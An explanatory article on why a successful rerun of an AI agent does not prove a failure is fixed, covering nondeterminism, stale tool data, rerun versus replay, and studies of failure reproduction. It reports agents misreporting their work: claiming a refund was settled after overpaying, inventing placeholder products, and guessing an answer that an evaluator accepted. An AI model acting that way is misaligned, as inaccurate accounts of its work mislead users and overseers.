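# Why a successful rerun does not show that an AI agent's failure has gone away

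## What does rerunning an AI agent test?

An AI agent is a large language model that works in steps. It reads some text, calls a software tool (such as a search, a database lookup or a payment), reads what the tool returns, and repeats this until it delivers a result. Agents now issue refunds, submit trades and delete files, so their mistakes can do more harm than a bad answer in a chat window. When an agent makes a mistake, the obvious response is to give it the same task again. Sometimes the second attempt succeeds even though nobody has changed anything.

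*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) contrasts traditional software, which gives the same output for the same input, with AI agents, which may pass a test in one run and fail it in the next with no change to the system. The contrast is slightly overstated, because traditional software has always had intermittent bugs. But variation is normal for an agent, and it limits what a second attempt can show.

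### One run, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work similarly. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the environment, and the user's request. Everything the model reads before it chooses its next step is its context. The model then writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from the more likely candidates. The response is either a final message or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it is a tool call, the program runs the tool and appends the tool response to the prompt, and the model reads the whole prompt again. This can repeat hundreds of times for one request, until the model writes a message with no tool call.

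In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A tool result from step two, right or wrong, is therefore still in the prompt at step twenty, unless the program has since compressed a long conversation into a summary. The agent's closing message can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

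*LedgerAgent* (2026) includes a customer-service run from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated support conversations. A customer wants to return a tablet and have the money refunded to a credit card. The agent reads the customer's account and all four orders, then offers to refund the tablet to the customer's Mastercard. Shop policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile, and the order record the agent had just read showed that the customer had paid by gift card. Every tool response was correct, but the model still offered the wrong refund method. Given the same data, it might get this right on a rerun.

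The full sequence of model outputs and tool responses in a run is its trajectory.

### A refund that comes right by itself

In an invented case where the data is wrong, a customer orders a coat for $90 and a scarf for $30. The customer cancels the scarf on the shop's website and gets the $30 back. A few seconds later, the customer opens the chat and asks the shop's agent to cancel and refund the rest of the order. When the agent looks up the order, the order system reads from a copy of the database that doesn't show the cancellation yet, so the tool response lists both items and a total of $120. The model calls the payment tool with $120. The payment goes through, which means the shop has refunded $30 too much, and the agent tells the customer that everything is settled.

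The next morning, an engineer reverses the payment, reopens the order, points the payment tool at a sandbox so that no money moves, and runs the same request again. By now all copies of the database match. The lookup returns one item at $90, the agent refunds $90, and the engineer writes "works now" on the ticket.

The database in the story is an ordinary one. DynamoDB, Amazon's hosted database, gives "eventually consistent" reads by default, and AWS's *Why doesn't my DynamoDB GetItem operation return the latest data* explains that such a read may miss data that a program wrote a moment earlier. It advises waiting a little and reading again, which the engineer did without meaning to. In SimpleDB, another Amazon database, the copies usually agree within a second, according to AWS's *Consistency*. The copies therefore agree long before anyone can investigate, but the next customer who cancels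 something and goes straight to the chat can run into the same failure. Both databases also offer a read that reflects every completed write. Having the lookup tool request that read would fix the problem, but in the story nobody has made the change.

A stale record leads to the wrong refund only if the agent accepts it without question, as agents often do. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) uses the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) likewise found that agents usually failed by confidently using wrong tool outputs and seldom by crashing. A wrong refund produced this way leaves no error message.

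*CARE* (2026) documents a similar failure in a production customer-service agent. The customer named one merchant, but the agent looked up an order from another. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the correction but then showed a confirmation card with the wrong order. The error apparently occurred because the old order remained in the conversation, not because of anything in the database. If the agent picked the right merchant at the start of a rerun, it would never reach the point where this failure occurred.

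### Rerun and replay

The engineer did a rerun, which is a new execution of the same task from the start, with the model and the tools live. In this case, the sandbox kept one tool from being live. A replay is an execution that takes some or all of its model outputs and tool responses from a recording. Usage in the literature is looser. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) uses "replay" for any repeated execution under a stated configuration, and separates live reruns from controlled replays with a frozen environment. Under either usage, evaluators must state which conditions they hold fixed.

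A rerun holds very little fixed beyond the request. Three things can differ from the run that failed:

- **The model's choices.** The model draws its tokens afresh, and may call another tool or pass another amount.
- **The context.** Memory, instructions or tool descriptions may have changed, sometimes by accident. Bolin mentions an early bug in which Codex failed to list its tools in a consistent order, so the same tools could reach the model as different text.
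- **The tool responses.** Databases move on, services time out, and a copy that was behind catches up.

A different tool response changes the context for the agent's next choice, and a different choice leads to a different tool call. Comparing only the final answers can miss these differences. In one of Khatchadourian's synthetic cases, Claude Sonnet 4 ran three times on a data record with a negative trade price. The recorded decision was always to quarantine the record, but in the first run alone, the agent also called a tool that escalates the matter to a human.

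Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, give much the same account of why a rerun rarely repeats a failing trajectory, and add that retries and routing change how many times a step runs. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repair or Resample?* that a full rerun samples all the earlier model decisions again. If the agent succeeds after a change, the success may therefore be due to the change or to the new samples. Replay can keep the earlier steps fixed, though it has limits of its own.

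### Four claims inside "it works now"

The engineer's note could mean any of the following:

- This run succeeded.
- The failure rate has fallen.
- The failure mechanism is gone.
- The agent is dependable in use.

The rerun supports the claim "this run succeeded" if the engineer checked the amount in the sandbox rather than just reading the agent's closing message. It gives almost no support to the other claims, which do not follow from one another either.

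The failure rate, the probability that a run fails under stated conditions, can drop without any repair. If the shop's winter sale ends and fewer customers cancel things in a hurry, fewer lookups hit an out-of-date copy and fewer refunds go wrong. The mechanism is still there, though, and can cause more failures at the next sale. The rate can also rise after a repair. If the shop switches its lookup to the stricter kind of read, which removes the mechanism, and in the same week moves to a new model that is worse at following refund policy, the overall rate can rise even though the stale-record failure is gone.

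*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a failure from the fault that causes it. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. A fault can be dormant, meaning that it is present in the system but produces no error until a particular input, its activation pattern, occurs. A rerun can therefore succeed while the fault is still present. Most internal faults alternate between dormant and active. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "elusive" when engineers cannot systematically reproduce its activation, and they hold that most of the development faults left in large, complex software are of this kind.

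Their definition of dependability is also looser than the everyday one. A dependable system may fail now and then, as long as it doesn't fail more often or more severely than is acceptable. Somebody has to specify how often it may fail and under what use.

A team can remove many faults without making a system noticeably more reliable for its users. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. By Zhao's rough estimate, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years prevents 0.2.

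### Which condition did the rerun sample?

A short formula keeps these claims apart. An agent meets many different conditions in use, where a condition is some state of the context and the tool responses, such as "the order record is out of date". The overall probability of failure is a weighted sum. For each condition, take how often it occurs and multiply by how often the agent fails when it does; then add up the results:

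$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{c} P(c) \times P(\text{failure} \mid c)$$

Here c stands for each condition in turn. The conditions must not overlap, and together they must cover everything the agent encounters. P(c) is the share of runs in which the agent encounters condition c, and P(failure | c) is the probability of failure in those runs. Reliability engineers call the list of demands and conditions, with their frequencies, the operational profile. A plainer name is *conditions of use*.

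Zhao gives a version of this sum for conventional software. With a deterministic program, the second factor is always 0 or 1, because the program either fails or doesn't for a given input and state. With an agent, it can be anything in between, because the model may choose differently under the same condition. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines a language model's failure probability as the chance of failing on the next task drawn from the profile, so a change in the profile alone can change that probability.

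Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested an agent that reads chemical hazard statements from European Chemicals Agency web pages, which were saved so that the source material could not vary. They ran it ten times on each of nine substances with each of three models. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, the agent did not fail in 18 valid runs on substances with a single hazard statement, and failed in 7 of 69 on substances with several. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of real requests would be for the first kind of substance and 80% for the second. With the raw proportions, the formula gives a failure probability of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 7/69, or about 8%. If the two shares were swapped, the same agent would have a failure probability of about 2%.

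All seven failures came from one substance. The model got it right at most three times in ten, and whenever it failed it returned no hazard statements. Checks on any of the other eight substances would have passed every time, and a single rerun of the failing substance could also have passed by chance. Nine substances is a tiny, hand-picked sample, so the percentages are weak evidence about chemical safety work in general, but the same pattern should appear whenever failures cluster under particular conditions.

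The refund agent is a harder case, because the engineer never reran the failing condition. The record was out of date in the original run but current by the time of the rerun the next morning. Repeating the rerun fifty times that morning would only show how the agent behaves with a current record, which nobody had doubted. The original failure would still be the only observation with an out-of-date record. People investigate after a delay, and the delay itself removes the condition they are investigating, so the rerun is not a random draw from the conditions of use. Even a random draw would not help much. If one request in fifty involves an out-of-date record, a single rerun at a random moment misses the condition 98% of the time.

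### When a rerun is good evidence

Rerunning a fully deterministic program with identical inputs gives excellent evidence of whether a failure has gone away. The inputs include everything the program reads, such as stored state, the clock and replies from other systems. Zhao notes that a design fault in such a program appears systematically for a fixed input and state. If the program failed yesterday and gives the right answer on the same inputs after someone edits one line, the edit has removed the failure for those inputs. If it passes without an edit, an input must have changed, and the next step is to find out which one.

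An agent can come close to this. Hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from token choice, but *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model with a fixed seed replays exactly when it handles a single stream of requests. If the refund agent runs on such a model, with the same starting context and a recording of the old lookup with its two items and $120, it will pay out the extra $30 every time until somebody changes its instructions or its model.

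## How often does the same failure return when an agent is run again?

Many agents call a hosted model and work with live websites or databases, so an engineer who reruns a failed task can't count on seeing the same failure. In *Repair or Resample?*, published in August 2026, Luan and colleagues measured how often the failure comes back. They collected 536 failed runs, repeated each three times without repairing anything, and checked whether the original failure recurred.

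### Where the failures came from

Luan and colleagues gave 200 web tasks to each of three frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, in which several agents with different roles pass work to one another. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed the checks built into the two benchmarks that supplied the tasks. Of these failures, 74 were on AssistantBench, a set of questions to answer from the open web, such as which supermarkets near Lincoln Park in Chicago sell ready-to-eat salad for under $15. The other 462 were on the hard subset of WebArena-Verified, which tests agents on websites built to resemble real ones, such as an online shop and its administration pages. According to ServiceNow's *Hard Subset*, the benchmark's developers estimated difficulty from the runs of eight agents, and almost half of the 258 tasks they chose have a predicted success rate of 20% or less.

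Three people independently labelled each failure, and a fourth settled the final label. The label marks the earliest step at which a correctable error led to the failure. It also lists one or more of four symptoms: the agents broke an explicit requirement, repeated themselves without progress, carried on past an unresolved error, or claimed something that did not match what they had done. A CrewAI run shows the last symptom. The task was to give the products and prices in a shop's most recent completed order. The agents answered with "Product A" and "Product B" without opening any page, and added that they would need to visit the administration page to get the actual data.

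Luan and colleagues used deepseek-v4-flash through a hosted service with the temperature set to 0, but that setting may have had no effect. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the model reasons before it answers unless the user turns this off, and temperature has no effect while reasoning is on.

Luan and colleagues call the labelled collection SymFail and their replay tool SymTrace. During the original run, SymTrace records every request to the model or to a tool, the response, and the order of events. A replay starts from the same task and the same initial state. Until it reaches the step that the annotators marked, SymTrace compares each request with the recorded request at that position. If the two match, SymTrace returns the recorded response instead of making a live call. If they differ, the replay stops. At the marked step, the model chooses afresh, and all later model and tool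 calls are live.

All 6,159 replayed steps matched the originals, but replaying a step does not repeat its side effects. If a recording contains a successful write to a database, the agents read that the write succeeded, but the database has not changed, and this may affect a later live step. Luan and colleagues did not exclude cases where this could happen.

### The original failure came back about two times in three

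Each failure went through three full reruns and three replays, for a total of 1,608 executions of each kind. The original failure appeared in 67.97% of the full reruns. For 41.42% of the failures, it appeared in all three full reruns. With replay, these figures rose to 80.78% and 52.43%.

The original failure did not appear in 515 of the 1,608 full reruns, about a third, although nobody had repaired anything. An engineer who closed the ticket whenever that failure was absent would have been wrong in all 515.

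If every failure had the same 68% chance of returning, it would return in all three reruns in 0.68³, or about 31%, of cases. The actual figure was 41%, so some failures must return nearly every time and others much less often. For replay, the same calculation gives 0.81³, or about 53%, which is almost exactly what Luan and colleagues found. With the early steps fixed, the reruns in which the failure did not return seem to be spread fairly evenly over the cases.

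One reason replay did not get closer to 100% is that most replays were short. In 381 of the 536 cases, SymTrace reused only two or three steps before running the agent live, and in these cases the original failure appeared 9.80 percentage points more often than in full reruns. The difference grew to 17.76 points with four to eight reused steps, and to 25.69 points with nine or more. A comparison in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) is consistent with this. In 134 of 144 branches that started from saved checkpoints with a fixed next action, two repeats of the same branch agreed on success or failure, although two runs can both fail for different reasons.

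Everything after the marked step can still vary. In one AG2 task, three replays were identical up to that step, but the model then gave three different unsupported answers. It made no tool call in between, so the differences came from the model alone. In another task, which asked for the route from Stephen King's hometown to the nearest national park, a tool responded differently. A request to Wikipedia's API succeeded in the original run (HTTP status 200) but failed in the replay because the client had sent too many requests (status 429). Luan and colleagues did not count such a replay as a reproduction, even when it failed in the same broad category, because the specific failure was different.

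### A missing failure is not a success

Luan and colleagues also tested whether full reruns completed the task, allowing up to three attempts per case. At least one attempt succeeded in 37 of the 536 cases (6.90%). Roughly one attempt in 40 succeeded, whereas about one rerun in three lacked the original failure in their other test. If reruns behaved alike in both tests, more than nine in ten of those that avoided the original failure must have failed in some other way.

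An agent can fail a long task in many ways. In one AG2 run on the national-park task, the agents fetched Wikipedia's page on Stephen King, asked for coordinates, received none, and fetched the same page again. A rerun that avoids this loop can still fail to find the coordinates, pick the right park, work out the route or return the result in the required format. Evaluators therefore need to record separately, for each rerun, whether the original failure occurred and whether the task succeeded.

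A run can pass while the original problem remains. One CrewAI task asked what percentage of New Year's Eves from 2014 to 2023 had snow in Chicago. The weather pages loaded their content dynamically, and the text the agents extracted did not include the observations they needed. Luan and colleagues retried the task with a plain rerun, with a prompt to reflect on the earlier answer, and with a prompt to criticise it. The observations were missing every time. With the reflection and criticism prompts, the agents reported that they could not determine the rate, and the evaluator marked both runs as failures. In the plain rerun, the agents answered 30% and said they were relying on general historical patterns. That run counted as a success because 30% was the accepted answer.

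A count over ten New Year's Eves has only eleven possible answers, so a plausible guess had a fair chance of being right. The evaluator checked the number without checking the evidence behind it. At least one of the 37 successes is therefore a lucky guess, and the data would still be missing the next time someone asked about Chicago's weather.

Other failures would probably have returned on every rerun. One task asked how much refund a customer should expect from orders cancelled in February 2023. The agents got an error when they tried to open `__SHOPPING__`, a placeholder address. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* explains that the benchmark's software replaces such placeholders with real addresses when the user supplies a configuration file, but in this run the agents still had the placeholder. They put "https://" in front of it and got another error. Without having seen any orders, they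 answered 58.99 instead of the correct 406.53.

A placeholder also appears where a real address should have been in the run with the invented products, so two of the four example traces from Luan and colleagues have this problem. If it is common among the 462 WebArena-Verified failures, then some failures in this study persist because of the test setup, and the success rate is lower than it would be on working sites. *PreAct* (2026) documents similar cases among agents that operate phones and desktop computers. Four tasks failed with all five random seeds and with both Claude and Gemini because of how the screens and the test software interacted, so a failure that returns every time may have nothing to do with the model's choices.

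### Successful runs often failed when repeated

Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 runs that had succeeded during data collection, three times each under the same configuration. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once when repeated.

One paper concludes that re-execution can "destabilize" successful outcomes, but selection is enough to explain much of this result. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. About 30 tasks will succeed in the first round. If an evaluator reruns only those 30, about nine will succeed again, even though the agent's chance of success on each task is still 30%. The success rate falls because the evaluator selected runs that had gone well partly by luck.

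Repeats of the 54 runs succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the original 600 runs. The 54 runs were therefore not pure luck, since the selected tasks were easier for these agents on average. But 48% is far below the success rate a reader would assume after seeing one successful run.

A team that reruns only its failures faces the same selection effect. Some of those failures were bad luck on tasks the agent often gets right, so some reruns will succeed even if nothing has been fixed.

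The results of Luan and colleagues' two tests are not quite consistent, though. If a rerun were just another draw with the same odds, a success followed by a failure would be as common as a failure followed by a success. If about 52% of the 64 original successes would fail on a repeat, that makes about 34 cases. About 34 of the 536 failures should then have succeeded on the first rerun, and more by the third, but only 37 succeeded in up to three attempts. A difference in the prompt may be part of the reason. When Luan and colleagues reran a failed case, they told the agents that an earlier attempt had failed or was uncertain.

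Mixed results are more common when fewer tasks are beyond the models' abilities. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, running each model three times on each task. In 268 of the 876 model-task pairs (30.6%), some runs succeeded and others failed. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, reports a similar figure of 28.0% over the first three valid attempts.

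*AeroCopilotBench* also measures variation in single steps. When a model left out a required step in a failed run, it often carried out that step in at least one of its other two runs of the task. The share of omitted steps for which this happened ranged from 44.4% to 89.2% across the twelve models and was above half for ten of them. The models could evidently perform most of these steps, but did not do so reliably.

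An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds when a task is rerun. Two of the models had similar averages: Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in 58.9% of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 59.4%. But on pass^3, the probability that all three runs of a task succeed, Qwen scored 50.7% and Gemini 42.5%. Qwen was therefore more consistent, despite its slightly lower average.

### Does feedback repair more than a plain rerun?

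If a plain rerun can succeed by chance, a repair method deserves credit only if it succeeds more often than a plain rerun. Luan and colleagues compared six ways of retrying the same 536 failures. In the first three, the agents started the whole task over, up to three times. In the other three, SymTrace made a single attempt, in which it replayed the recording of the failed run up to a chosen step, added an instruction there, and let the rest run live.

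| Method | What the agents received | Attempts | Cases that then succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | The task again | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Self-reflection | The earlier final answer and a request to reflect on what might be wrong with it | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Critic | The earlier final answer and a fixed instruction to check assumptions and evidence | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Last step | A general instruction to re-check, at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
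| Random step | The same general instruction, at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Suspicious step | An instruction naming the symptom and the evidence for it, at a step that showed one | 1 | 20.15% |

Neither self-reflection nor the critic prompt beat a plain rerun. Their lower scores could be chance, so the comparison does not show that feedback made things worse, but it does cast doubt on a common way of presenting such methods. Luan and colleagues point out that earlier studies of both techniques reported that success rose over successive trials. It would rise even if the feedback were useless, because each trial is another chance to succeed. However, the versions tested here were limited, because the agents saw their earlier final answer but not the steps that had led to it.

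In the suspicious-step method, fixed rules check each completed step for signs of the four symptoms, such as an error message or a second request to the same address. A language model then confirms or rejects each finding without seeing the correct answer. The run stops at the first step that scores above a threshold, and SymTrace replays the run up to that step. The agents then receive an instruction to reconsider the step given the evidence.

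This worked for 108 cases, compared with 20 for the random step. Both methods used replay and had one attempt, so sampling again from partway through a run cannot explain the difference. The method used more calls to outside services than the plain reruns on all three frameworks, but produced between 1.8 and 3.6 times as many successes per call.

The suspicious-step method differs from the random-step method both in where it intervenes and in what it tells the agents, so the comparison can't show which difference helped. Luan and colleagues acknowledge this. To separate the two, they would have to give the general instruction at the suspicious step, or a specific one at a random step. They also use "repair" to mean only that the benchmark's evaluator accepted the result. Each of the 108 repairs is a single success, and since more than half of the repeats failed in the reverse test, some of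 these repairs would probably fail if run again.

### Who decides that two failures are the same?

A language model judged whether each rerun and replay had reproduced the original failure. A failure counted as reproduced only if the new run's record showed the same symptom and the same specific mechanism at a step with a similar role in the task. Luan and colleagues audited 72 of these judgments. They agreed with 64, found five wrong and could not decide on three. Weighted to represent the full set, the error rate was 3.30%, or 6.96% if the undecided judgments are counted as wrong. In all five errors, the judge had missed a recurrence, so the true reproduction rates are probably a little higher than the published ones.

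The human labels behind the judgments are weaker. All three annotators picked the same step in 73.88% of cases, but they agreed on the complete label, meaning the step and every symptom, in only 39.18%. In 100 cases, the fourth person's final label matched none of the three annotators' labels. A judge can therefore compare runs with a label consistently even if other careful readers would dispute that label.

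"The same failure" can also mean an error that recurs across different tasks with the same trigger. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to explain what triggered a failure, then builds new tasks that keep the trigger and change the rest. For example, if an agent computed a total and stopped without saving the required report, the new tasks use other data and file formats but still require a saved file. The error counts as a behaviour of the agent if it returns in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks. It counts as returning in a task if it occurs in any attempt. This rule suits intermittent errors, because a single run without the error does not rule it out. *ProbeAgent* also relies on a language model to decide whether an error has recurred, so its results share that uncertainty.

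### One model on hard tasks

Luan and colleagues ran their repair experiments on 15 and 16 June 2026 with a single model, DeepSeek's V4-Flash. They could not confirm which company's servers had handled the requests or which version of the model was running. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released a retrained version at the end of July, with the same structure and size. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* lists a score of 54.4 for the new version on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and 7.3 for the earlier preview. Anyone who repeats the study today under the same model name may well be testing a much more capable model.

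How often a rerun succeeds depends as much on the tasks as on the model. Since 89% of the original runs failed, most of these tasks were beyond the agents as Luan and colleagues had set them up, which keeps the share of successful reruns low. If a deployed agent handles most of its requests correctly, its failures are more likely to be occasional lapses on tasks it can do. A rerun after a failure will then succeed more than 6.90% of the time, and each success will look as if the problem has been fixed.

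## Why do identical runs give different results?

An agent can fail at a task it usually gets right even when nobody has changed its instructions, data or tools. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software that runs the model picks each token partly at random. The rest comes from rounding on the servers, and it remains even if an engineer turns off the random choice.

### How a model picks a token

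Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability and T is the temperature. Suppose the refund agent has only two plausible next tokens. One starts a call to the order lookup and has a score of 2. The other starts a reply to the customer and has a score of 1. The agent skips the lookup in 27% of runs at temperature 1, 12% at 0.5 and less than 1% at 0.2. The formula is undefined at zero, so by convention temperature 0 means the software always takes the token with the highest score.

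Evaluators can't always control temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it. Even where the setting exists, it may not work as documented. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 0.7 and got identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs. This result greatly overstated the model's consistency. The runs began to vary normally only after Mehta changed a second setting, top_p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens.

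### Why temperature 0 still varies

At temperature 0, identical scores always lead to the same token, so any variation must come from the scores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this variation to the order in which computers add numbers. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order can change the total.

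Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Token A's score is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04, and token B's score is 10.1.

- If the computer starts from 10.0 and adds the small numbers one by one, the first step gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0. The same happens three more times. A ends up with 10.0, and B wins.
- If the computer adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16. Adding 10.0 gives 10.16, which rounds to 10.2, and A wins.

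Real hardware keeps more digits than this, so the order matters only when two tokens nearly tie. But an agent may write thousands of tokens in a run, and one near-tie is enough to make two runs diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the order changes mainly because servers process requests in batches of different sizes. A batch combines requests from many users, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the customer who asks for a refund at noon may get slightly different scores from the engineer who repeats the request at midnight. A common explanation is that a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable sequence, but this is mostly wrong for language models. When the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication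 1,000 times on one chip, every result was identical to the last bit.

In experiments reported in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), changing the number of requests in a batch could alter an output, but changing the text of the other users' requests never did. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sums also depend on how much of a prompt the server reads at once and how much it adds token by token. Caching can therefore matter too. Agents send a growing prompt again at every step, and servers often reuse their earlier work on it, so these differences have many chances to arise. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also identifies the number and type of graphics chips as causes, and reports that the problem is worst in models that reason at length before they answer.

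This also explains why a local model with a fixed seed can replay exactly when it handles a single stream of requests: its batch never changes. (Outright server faults, such as those Anthropic has had, are a separate matter.)

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, and a reader would hardly notice the difference.

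Sometimes the answer changes as well. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school maths problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B at temperature 0 and changed only the load on the server. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Overall accuracy barely moved, with Qwen scoring between 93.7% and 94.0% at all three loads. The average therefore doesn't show that individual problems were going from right to wrong and back.

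### What exact repetition costs

Batch-invariant kernels fix this by adding up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

Making runs exactly repeatable slows the server down. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab with the small model Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvement. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that on shared servers, if one request needs exact repetition, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. In its example, this cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly keep deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

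By November 2026, researchers had considerably reduced the slowdown from making runs exactly repeatable. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant instead of changing the kernels, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% to response times, whereas the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a widely used serving program, more than doubles them. Xin and colleagues fix the choice of kernel in advance, which makes tokens take 4% to 17% longer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the model family that Luan and colleagues used, describes batch-invariant kernels with negligible overhead. Teams that run their own models can therefore repeat test runs exactly without slowing them much, but customers of a hosted model can do so only if the provider offers it.

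Exact repetition is also possible above temperature 0. Xin and colleagues fixed the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, and reproduced 512 outputs bit for bit on each of three models at temperature 1. But outputs match only if the model, the hardware and software configuration, and the input are all exactly the same, and even a new timestamp in a tool response changes the input.

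### From one token to a different tool call

A changed word matters more in an agent than in a chat, because it can change what the agent does next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, a component of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

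In the first run, the agent then searched a single file whose location it had assumed. In the second, it searched the whole directory. The tool responses therefore differed, and from then on the model read different text in each run. In the first run, the agent edited the right file but put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. In the second, it looked more closely at the surrounding code and solved the task.

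This pair shows that two runs with the same starting point can end in opposite results, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. It doesn't prove that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome, since the model made many more choices afterwards. Testing that would require continuing the run many times from each wording and comparing the success rates.

Identical runs normally split early. With DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. Both splits came within about the first 1% of the run.

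Most early differences may be harmless, though. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use applications such as Gmail and Notion. Twenty-two models each tried 108 tasks three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 286 succeeded every time, 1,485 failed every time and 515 (22.5%) had mixed results. Lee compared the successful and failed runs within the mixed pairs. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in most of the successful runs, then measured how closely each run's tools matched the list.

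For the first half of the run, successful and failed runs matched the list about equally well. The difference became statistically significant only at the three-quarter mark. The first tool call did not predict the outcome either. But once an agent called a tool that was not on the list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too. This suggests that many runs go wrong gradually, long after their texts start to differ.

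The data don't fully support Lee's claim that the deviations are a cause of failure. An agent that already has bad information may try unusual tools to recover, in which case the unusual calls are a symptom of the problem. Lee also assumes that random token choice is the only difference between runs of the same pair, although small differences in the tools or servers could contribute.

Lee estimates from the same data that if the one-third of runs with the poorest match were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. Restarting would help users, but it would not repair the failure mechanisms and would make them harder to notice.

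### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

The Django runs come from a much larger experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, released in February 2026. They tested agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which automated tests decide whether the agent's change works. They combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Mistral's Devstral-2), two programs that run them as agents (nano-agent and R2E-Gym), and two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total.

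Most papers report the success rate from a single run of each task. Over ten runs of the same setup, the best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.6, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who tested this agent once before and once after a change that had no effect could therefore report a five-point gain.

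At temperature 0, the same agent's results still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The setting also made DeepSWE-preview much worse in nano-agent, where it solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 for repeatability would still have got varying results, and they would have come from what is in effect a weaker agent than the one customers use. Devstral-2 did about equally well at both temperatures tested, so how much temperature affects performance depends on the model.

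### The chance of one success and the chance of no failure

An overall score moves less than the results on single tasks, because a new failure on one task often cancels a new success on another. Two other measures bring out the variation. For a task that succeeds with probability p in each independent run, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do:

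$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k$$

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate both measures from a larger number of runs. If a task succeeded in s of n runs, the estimates for that task are:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k \approx \frac{\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

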